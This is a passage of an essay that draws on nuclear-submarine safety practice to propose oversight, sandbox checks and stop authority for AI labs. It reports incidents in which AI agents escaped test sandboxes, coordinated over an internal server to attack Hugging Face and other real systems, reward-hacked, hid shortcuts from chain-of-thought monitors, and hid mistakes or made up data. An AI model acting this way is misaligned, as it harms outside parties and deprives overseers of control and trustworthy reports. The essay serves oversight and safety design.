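Internal use gets a lighter check. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its past commitments, says its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit is complete. Staff then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within "a reasonable period of time". By then, hundreds of people might depend on the model for their work, which would make a refusal much more disruptive. Anthropic retired the goal containing this rule in October 2026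 and has yet to publish a replacement.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic says its users become careless about approvals because the overwhelming majority of their reviews turn up nothing malicious. If an engineer answers 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the engineer will see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Psychologists have measured this effect in visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing code is a different task, and a programmer might be more careful than a volunteer, but dangerous changes are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

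Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that review means little unless the reviewer understands the system well enough to detect a failure. They call it a "veneer of human oversight" when a company adds a person only to approve a predetermined decision. An engineer who approves a 2,000-line change without being able to explain what it does also provides only a veneer of oversight, however conscientious he is.

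The most direct remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Software can decide the harmless cases, which saves human attention for acts such as copying weights. Airports also insert fake images of weapons into the scanner's display, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how much the screeners miss. An AI company could similarly plant harmless but plainly wrong requests among the real ones.

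A third remedy is to make pausing the default when reviewers are inattentive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A hurried reviewer who follows that rule will stop safe work too often, but this is usually less harmful than letting dangerous work continue.

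### Why copies of a program fail together

Hardware parts wear out at different times, so a spare often works when the first one fails. Software fails because of bugs instead, and every copy of a program has the same bugs, so a spare copy fails on the same input as the original. Engineers therefore hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write different programs for the same job and taking a vote among their outputs.

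In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

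Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared failures involved programs from different universities, whose writers had not worked together.

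Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate programmers tend to stumble on the same hard ones. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is:

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

If failures were independent, the probability of two programs failing together would be the first term alone. Suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. On average, a program then fails 0.5 per cent of the time, so if failures were independent, two would fail together 0.0025 per cent of the time. They actually fail together 0.25 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often, even though the programmers never spoke to each other.

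Supporters of the voting method, notably Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues in Los Angeles, objected that the experiment used students and a small problem, and did not follow the careful development process they recommended. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, fairly, that they had tested only whether engineers may assume independence, and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. Les Hatton calculated from the same data in 1997 that three programs voting would still be about 45 times as reliable as one. If the programs had failed independently, they would have been more than 800 times as reliable, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overstated the system's safety.

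### Shared errors among language models

Two copies of one language model have the same weights, so they share far more than Knight and Leveson's students did. Their answers differ somewhat because words are selected partly at random. A second copy can therefore catch a mistake that the first made by chance, but it will be much worse at catching one that the model makes nearly every time.

Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when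 they came from different developers.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues looked at what this does to AI reviewers in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure of similarity has to remove that effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree about 81 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 90 per cent of the time instead, their similarity is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than their accuracy explains and 1 means complete agreement. The published measure refines this calculation by using the probability each model assigns to every answer.

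Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for answer quality. They also found models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures may not hold for today's models reviewing code. The trend is still discouraging for a company that expects more capable models to be better at checking each other's work.

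Results from AI reviewers can look better than this. In early tests, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 look for misbehaviour in records of coding agents' work, and it caught 91 per cent of 187 subtle simulated attacks. The test used only deliberate attacks, so it did not measure how often the model would notice an honest mistake that it would have made itself.

### One change and three checks

Suppose an engineer asks a model to let a training sandbox download software from one approved site. The model writes a rule that accepts any site whose name ends with the approved name. A stranger could register a longer name with the same ending, and the sandbox could then connect to a computer outside the company's control.

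The model checks its work by writing two tests, one that the approved site loads and one that an unrelated site does not. Both pass. A second copy of the model reviews the change, which follows a familiar pattern and passes its tests, and recommends approval. The engineer has a meeting in five minutes. He reads the summary, sees the favourable review and clicks "approve".

None of the three checks was independent. The model that wrote the change ran the first check and tested only the cases it had thought of. The second reviewer saw the change fresh but had the same weights, and therefore probably the same blind spot. The engineer's training and experience differ from the model's, so his check could have been independent, but he relied on the model's summary and its review. He had also requested the change, so a strict two-person rule would count him as an author and require somebody else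 to approve it.

As an invented example, suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake in 100 of 10,000 changes. If the reviewers worked independently, the second copy would miss 20 per cent of these mistakes and a hurried engineer would miss half, so 10 would get through. With high dependence at both steps, the formula that Swain and Guttmann proposed for nuclear plants raises the miss rates to 60 and 75 per cent, and 45 mistakes get through.

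The engineer could restore some independence by reading the change before the review, just as the second technician at a warhead should read the gauge before hearing a colleague's answer. A test would be a better check because it would not depend on anyone's reading of the change. Before the model starts, somebody else could write a test from the original request that tries to reach forbidden sites from inside the sandbox, including sites with names close to the approved one. That person would still have to think of the similar names, but would not have just read a persuasive explanation of why the rule was correct.

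## Operating by written procedure

The engineer in that example had no instructions on what to check before he clicked "approve". A sailor who opens a valve on a nuclear ship works from an approved list of steps, which gives the reading each gauge should show afterwards.

### Adding water to a reactor

The Navy calls a planned operation an evolution. Its reactor manuals are secret, so the evolution below is simplified and partly invented. The crew has to pump water into the reactor's cooling system to replace small losses.

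The engineering officer of the watch runs the plant from a control room. Before a job starts, a supervisor reviews the current version of the procedure with the sailors who will carry it out. They discuss which readings to expect and which would make them stop.

The procedure begins with a valve line-up, a list of every valve on the water's path and its required position. One sailor takes the list into the engine room, matches the number on each valve's label to the number on the list, sets the valve and initials the line. A second qualified sailor then goes round alone with a separate copy and checks every valve again.

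When the officer orders the pump started, the operator repeats the order before carrying it out, and the officer confirms it. This takes a few seconds and gives both people a chance to notice a wrong pump number. Once the pump is running, sailors write down the tank level, pressure and temperature at fixed intervals. If the tank is emptying faster than the cooling system is filling, some of the water is going to the wrong place.

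Suppose the next step calls for a pump pressure between 40 and 50 units, and the gauge shows 30. The operator stops and tells the officer. A valve may be half shut, the gauge may be wrong, or the procedure may have been written for a different pump, and the crew has to find out which before going on. If the procedure is at fault, nobody may just pencil in a new number. Bowman told Congress that even a minor change to a technical manual went through formal correspondence, with the recorded agreement of everyone at headquarters with a stake in it.

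The accident at Three Mile Island included a line-up error. Two valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators should have been open but were shut, probably since a test two days earlier. When the main pumps failed, the emergency pumps started and pushed against the closed valves for eight minutes before an operator noticed. The presidential commission concluded that the delay barely affected the damage but added to the confusion in the control room. A second person checking the valve positions after the test would probably have found both valves shut.

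### Operators who understand the plant

A crew that only follows its procedures will also follow faulty ones. Sullivan included "deficient operational procedures" among the known faults behind the loss of Thresher. At the time, crews had to cut off steam to the engines after a reactor shutdown. This kept the reactor from cooling too fast but also removed the remaining propulsion. Following this procedure exactly may have reduced the Thresher crew's chance of reaching the surface. The Navy later let crews keep using some of that steam and shortened the restart.

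Naval Reactors therefore wants operators to know why each step is there. Bowman also insisted on "forceful backup, from young sailor to commanding officer", meaning that anyone who sees a colleague about to make a mistake must speak up, whatever their ranks.

Admiral Rickover first selected candidates by interview. Former candidates say he seated them in a chair with shortened front legs and sent them to a broom cupboard after a poor answer. The candidates he accepted and the enlisted operators all spent about six months in classrooms and another six on a working training reactor. They then had to qualify again for each watch position on their own ship.

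The engineers at headquarters train for almost as long. In Bowman's time they took an introductory course lasting several months, then spent two weeks at a training reactor, six months on graduate-level nuclear engineering and three weeks in a shipyard. Many stayed for their whole careers, so a junior engineer who helped design a component might be responsible for it years later, when it was at sea.

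Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints in full the 1979 magazine article in which Rickover set out his doctrine. He despised the idea that a manager could run a technical programme without understanding it. He wanted people to feel that they owned their jobs and would stay in them indefinitely, and he thought that when a committee shares responsibility, nobody has it. But he still had an independent source check his own work, because "even the most dedicated individual makes mistakes".

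Rickover disliked shared responsibility, and the signature on a line-up sheet avoids it by making one person responsible for each valve. SUBSAFE's three offices avoid it too, because each is responsible for a different decision.

Yang concludes from Rickover's career that nothing can substitute for good people. This may be true, but the Navy had no way to compare the candidates it accepted with those it rejected, because the rejected candidates never ran a reactor. Nobody knows, therefore, how much the interviews contributed beyond the training.

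### Casualty drills

Some emergencies leave no time to look up the written procedure. The Navy calls an equipment failure or an accident a casualty, and its crews memorise the first few actions for the most urgent casualties, such as a steam leak or flooding. They perform those actions at once, then open the procedure, check what they have done and continue with the remaining steps.

During a drill, a supervisor simulates the casualty and the watch responds on the real plant while others time and grade them. Roughly once a year, examiners from outside the ship come aboard to set their own drills, question the crew and read the logs. Drills also test the procedure, because a step that looks sensible on paper may be impossible for one person to do or may require a valve that nobody can reach.

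OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes, unless they can show the alarm is false, resembles a memorised first action. The company could test whether the rule works at three in the morning by raising an unannounced alarm on a real training run. A needless pause would waste some computing time, but a submarine takes a much greater risk when its crew practises shutting down the reactor at sea.

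### Work on certified systems

SUBSAFE applies procedural compliance to repairs and construction. Its engineers use diagrams to mark the boundary around the parts that the strict rules cover. A mechanic must follow a process called re-entry control to work on any part inside that boundary.

Suppose a valve on a seawater pipe needs a new seal. Before anyone loosens a bolt, a supervisor opens a form that identifies the joint, the work and the standard it has to meet. The yard issues a seal that it has tracked since delivery, so nobody can fit a similar one made of the wrong material. The mechanic records how tightly he fastened the bolts and signs. Somebody tests the joint under pressure and signs for the result, and a third person certifies that it is back in its approved condition.

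These signed records are the objective quality evidence that SUBSAFE certification depends on. If the record of the pressure test is missing, the joint is not certified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. The record is needed because a badly fastened joint can look identical to a good one from outside. Old records become less reliable as parts corrode and wear, so the Navy schedules repeat inspections of critical equipment, and a boat must pass them to keep operating without restrictions.

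The rules inside the boundary change quite often. The Navy revised SUBSAFE's certification criterion 37 times in its first 11 years, so an AI company that keeps rewriting its safety framework isn't necessarily being careless. That depends on whether the company makes each revision in response to a technical finding or an inconvenient deadline.

### How procedure decays

The Navy had selected and trained the crew of the attack submarine USS Hampton and given them written procedures, which required them to check the chemistry of the reactor's water every day. In 2007, sailors skipped the checks for more than a month and filled in the logs as though they had done them. The Navy discovered this during a routine examination that September, removed the captain the following month and punished several other crew members. It said the reactor had not been harmed.

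The chemistry checks guard against corrosion, which may take years to show. A sailor who skipped one would have seen no alarm and no damage the next day, and the invented figures probably looked much like real ones. Written procedures are least reliable for dull checks like these, which almost always produce the same result.

The other case involved the exams meant to test operators' knowledge. In February 2014 the Navy announced that senior sailors at its reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on the written test for instructors. That August the programme's director, Admiral John Richardson, told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years and that the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors. The exam records had looked normal throughout. The Navy found out because a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

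These sailors knew they were breaking the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a less obvious kind of decay in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 shuttle disaster. She called it normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. In her account, the engineers who saw hot gas erode the booster seals openly analysed the damage and wrote down why it was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next.

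Signatures offer little protection against this, because a standard can loosen even when every document is accurate. Signed records can show that an inspector measured the erosion, but someone still has to compare today's limit with the original one. An AI company would need to make the same comparison for its alarms, since a team that has dismissed fifty harmless ones has good, documented reasons to dismiss the next.

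### Change control for training runs

In software, change control means that nobody alters an important system without a recorded request, a review and a way to undo the change. AI companies can undo changes more easily than shipyards can, because they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A rollback works only if somebody notices the problem and knows which changes to reverse, so it needs the same records a shipyard keeps.

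Training tasks need something like SUBSAFE's control of materials. To test the effect of flawed tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Ordinary training would contain a much smaller share of such tasks, so the experiment exaggerates the danger, but it shows why someone should certify each task before it is used in training. Since its month-long freeze in April, Anthropic has required tasks and their scoring to follow an agreed specification.

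The closest thing AI companies have to a written procedure for releases is the safety framework. A crew could not operate from one, because it rarely specifies who runs each test, in what order, and what that person should do when a result is ambiguous. The reports companies publish with new models are more like SUBSAFE's file of evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, separately assesses cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

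### The penalty that reached the wrong text

Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating, so most try not to reward or punish what it contains, in case the model learns to cheat without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well.

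Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

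This was one small run that did not yield a production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. That is fair evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though not that it caused the extra cheating.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. It found that a fraction of its runs had trained on the chain of thought because of several misconfigurations in code that had become messy over the years. Neither company intended this, and the settings presumably looked fine to whoever launched each run.

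A verified line-up could have caught both errors with little effort. Before the run, an engineer would give the scoring software two transcripts with identical answers, only one of which contains a confession of cheating in its reasoning. If the scores differ, the reasoning is reaching the scorer. The engineer would repeat the test several times, because some scorers give slightly different scores each time. This test is better than rereading the configuration because it checks what the scorer actually receives, just as an operator checks a valve's position by hand instead of relying on the drawing.

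### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic's other failure did damage outside the company. Anthropic had hired the firm Irregular to build cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

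Anthropic discovered this only in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three incidents. In one, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and accessed several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on a public software site, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

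In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which happened in January, so the connection had been open in some tests for about six months. A single attempt to load an outside web page from inside the test would have revealed the open connection in seconds. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

Regular readings would have helped too. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so hourly checks of the outgoing connections would have given someone at least ten chances to notice. Both companies instead relied on a sentence in the instructions, which would not count as evidence under SUBSAFE because it described an intention rather than a measurement.

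A sealed test would not have made the models safe. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the incident because it relied on the claim in the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A person or program deciding whether to stop a test should therefore check the network traffic, whatever the model has written about it.

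### A line-up check for an agent test

The check below is an invented example for a test that should have no internet access. The engineer who built the test does every step. Someone from another team then repeats steps 2 to 6 with a separate copy of the list and, where possible, different tools.

| Step | Required result | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the test's configuration with the approved version | They match exactly | Stop and get the new version approved |
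| 2. From inside the sandbox, try to contact an outside server that the company owns, by name, by numerical address and through the software installer | Every attempt fails, and the server records no contact | Disconnect the sandbox and find the open route |
| 3. Search the public internet for the name of each fictional target | No real organisation uses it | Rename the target |
| 4. Complete the task using only the permitted systems | The task has a solution | Repair the task or drop it |
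| 5. Read the agent's instructions | They list the permitted targets and forbid all others | Rewrite them and repeat this step |
| 6. Make a harmless forbidden request from a dummy agent | The monitor blocks it, ends the run and alerts the person on watch | Do not start until the monitor works |
| 7. Ask the person on watch to stop a dummy run | Every process ends within a minute | Repair the stop control and try again |

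Both engineers sign, and their approval lapses as soon as anyone changes the configuration, just as approval of a submarine joint would lapse if someone reopened it.

Step 2 would probably have caught all four of Anthropic's incidents. Step 3 would have caught the shared company name, and step 4 would have caught the broken tasks that led some of the models to look for targets elsewhere. Much of the list follows what Anthropic now asks of its outside testers, who must verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. The second engineer and the signature that expires come from the Navy.

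Nobody could do this by hand for thousands of runs. The company could have people check each test design and let software repeat steps 1, 2 and 6 before every run. But separate programs should build and check the sandbox, because one mistake in a shared program could make both the sandbox and the check wrong.

The list covers only the escape routes its author has thought of. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July through a flaw nobody knew about, and that sandbox might have passed all seven steps. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model try to escape, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Step 2 would not apply to a test like that, so its safety would depend on clear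 limits and a monitor that can stop the run.

### Work that no procedure covers

Researchers at an AI company spend much of their time on work that nobody has done before, so no one can write a step-by-step procedure for it. The Navy has the same problem with a new submarine, so it takes the boat down in stages with another ship nearby. The sea trial plan sets how deep the crew can go before stopping to inspect, even though it does not predict what will happen at each depth.

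A laboratory could do this by drawing a boundary like SUBSAFE's. Researchers could try any idea inside a sandbox without paperwork. Strict procedure would apply only to the few things that could let harm out or hide it, such as the network connection, the model weights, the scoring software and the monitors. This would also keep the number of checks small enough for people to take them seriously.

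Internal deployment is harder to contain, because staff use the new model on the company's real systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that this stage appeared to have no governance. They thought companies might well run internal models with weaker safeguards than public ones, partly because safeguards can make a model less capable, but they had no public evidence either way.

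*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, and Anthropic has used one in its biology and security tests. These internal models may have access to training systems, security controls and weights that no customer could reach.

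The summer's incidents confirmed that companies were running powerful agents without the safeguards they apply to public models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models had also run without the filters and monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models used inside the companies may not have had much safety testing.

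Most of this evidence comes from tests that measure how dangerous a model is, where there is good reason to switch safeguards off. Much less is public about everyday use. But in August Anthropic wrote that it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies employees could still do this. It had also only just extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents.

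The law does little to fill the gap. Under California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, developers must report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but here too they choose their own safeguards. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, Delaney and colleagues want it to write down why the model is safe. Stix and colleagues would add a board to oversee the model's use and rules on which staff may use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what the models they use internally can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them.

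Civilian reactors have a more precise rule for running without a safeguard. If one of a plant's two emergency cooling systems breaks down, a typical American licence allows the plant to keep operating for 72 hours. If the staff have not repaired the system by then, they must begin shutting the reactor down. An AI company could likewise let a team switch off a model's safeguards for a named test if a sealed sandbox, a live monitor and a person on watch took their place and the permission expired on a fixed date. The safeguards would stay on for a model that hundreds of employees use for ordinary work.

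## Reporting near misses and stopping work

A permission that expires on a fixed date works only if somebody speaks up when a team continues past that date. The nuclear Navy asks its crews to report accidents and small errors, including near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

### How a reactor problem travels

Suppose a sailor opens the wrong valve during a line-up, and a second sailor notices the mistake before anyone starts the pump. No water has gone to the wrong place, and no gauge reading has changed. The second sailor still reports it to the officer of the watch, who tells the ship's engineer and the captain.

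The crew then holds what the Navy calls a critique. As former sailors describe it, everyone involved writes down what they did and saw before talking to the others, so that one person's memory doesn't influence the others' accounts. A senior officer goes through the statements with them, usually within a day, and establishes the order of events before anyone argues about causes. The cause might be a worn label or a badly worded step, and someone has to fix it by a set date.

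A minor case may end there. If the error meets the Navy's reporting criteria, the captain also reports it to his superiors in the fleet and to Naval Reactors. The Navy does not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how small an error can be and still require a report. Bowman told Congress that his staff worked on small problems to prevent bigger ones. On every issue, they asked how anyone knew the facts, what the worst outcome could be, who disagreed, and "What other ships and places could be affected?"

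Asking whether other ships have the same problem probably adds the most safety. If the valve's label was wrong on the drawing, every submarine built from it has the same wrong label. Naval Reactors can warn all of them and correct the drawing, because it is responsible for every reactor in the fleet. It also teaches its staff about other organisations' mistakes. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia reported in 2003 that Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of the Challenger accident since 1996.

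### Blame and candour

Rickover wanted a named person to be responsible for every job. In a passage that Bowman read to Congress, Rickover argued that nobody is really responsible unless you can "point your finger at the person" when something goes wrong.

Writers on high-reliability organizations worry more that fear of blame will keep people quiet. Weick and Sutcliffe retell the story of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The captain redirected airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

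Both approaches can produce honest reports. Suppose a sailor gets a mild reprimand if he confesses an error, and a punishment twenty times as bad if he hides it and is found out. A purely selfish sailor would confess only if the chance of discovery were above one in twenty. The Navy's near-continuous audits raise that chance, and the ceremony on Carl Vinson lowered the penalty sailors could expect for confessing. If an organisation punishes errors but rarely inspects, most errors will go unreported.

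American aviation separates the office that collects reports from the one that punishes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

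AI companies also have reason to fear candour because a written warning can become evidence in court. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. It is possible to protect an employee who reports a problem without protecting a company that ignores the report.

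### What protects a junior who says stop

Naval Reactors expects even a young sailor to correct the captain, but this is hard to do when the captain seems sure of himself. In February 2001, the nuclear submarine USS Greeneville was demonstrating an emergency surfacing off Hawaii, with 16 civilian guests aboard, when it struck a Japanese training ship, the Ehime Maru, killing nine people. A technician had data showing a ship close by but did not press the point. The second-in-command thought the captain was rushing but did not say so.

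Either man could have spoken up, but he would then have had to persuade the captain. A sailor on a carrier's flight deck can call a stop without persuading anyone, because it takes effect at once and the officers judge it afterwards. An engineer at an AI company would need the same two protections: a control that halts the training run immediately and a written promise that a needless stop will not count against them. One person should be enough to stop a run, since stopping it rarely endangers anybody.

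### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI meant the agents in its July 2026 hacking tests to work separately and offline. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They turned an internal software server into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they covered and could redact non-public information. Their agreement excluded the company's safeguards and its response from the investigation, so the account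 of what the staff knew comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The work continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
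| 5 July | After the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response had not grasped what the message board meant | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
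| 25 July | The investigation had identified the main model involved | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the decision to stop the tests. Somebody at OpenAI knew about the board throughout, but the people who restarted work on 7 July did not understand its importance. The Navy would have sent the May report to one office that covers every ship. An organisation following high-reliability theory, as Dietterich summarises it, would have circulated the report until it reached someone with the right expertise. Either method would have given the people responding in July a better chance of recognising the problem.

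The rebuilt server also shows why a restart needs as much care as a stop. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Nobody had dealt with the reason they kept looking for a way out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training agents to report a broken task and stop. This gives agents something like a sailor's right to halt the job, though they might also learn to call a hard task impossible.

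Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last running version from the same model family. It is building a tool that can find and stop tests across the company.

OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved the monitor using records of the same incident. Staff had already received three warnings by 5 July, so a fourth would have helped only if it had changed their decision.

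Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet the release dates, according to the passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said no new protections followed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal concerns about security back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

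OpenAI replied that it takes every report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). It may well have such channels. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns about "no bad news" cultures, in which warnings never reach the top, but these two warnings did. The executives who received them also wanted the models released on time. SUBSAFE avoids this conflict by giving the decision to an engineer who has no launch date to meet.

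### Other incidents at OpenAI

There have been other cases like the attack on Hugging Face. 杨, relaying The New York Times' reporting, says there have been more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems did something alarming that nobody had asked for. The systems tried to break into organisations, including US government websites, and uploaded files to the public internet without permission.

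Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside computers, but OpenAI has the most known incidents. That count is a poor measure of how dangerous OpenAI's models are relative to others, because a company that searches its records will find more incidents than one that does not. Critics who treat every disclosure as proof of guilt give other companies a reason not to search.

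OpenAI's systems also hid their mistakes and made up data, so a company cannot rely on agents to report their own errors, just as the Navy could not rely on USS Hampton's chemistry logs.

### Who can stop the work now

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the researchers and security engineers who receive a severe alert can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an experiment if nobody responds to the alert. In August, it still had to clarify who decides on larger steps, such as isolating systems or approving a restart.

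The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review of the July incident, according to Fortune (2026). The committee has a stronger power over releases. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, but a board committee can't respond to an alarm at night.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have named who approves a release, but neither they nor OpenAI appear to have published a rule that lets any employee stop a training run.

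### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop. Anthropic did this in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the strongest safeguards might require help from governments.

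Chris Painter of METR worried at the time that, without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is somewhat persuasive for a pause of many months, but much less so for a stop of a few days or weeks. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. The best argument against the change is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, so a company that drops the promise when stopping becomes more expensive was never really bound by it.

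### Deciding beforehand what is decisive

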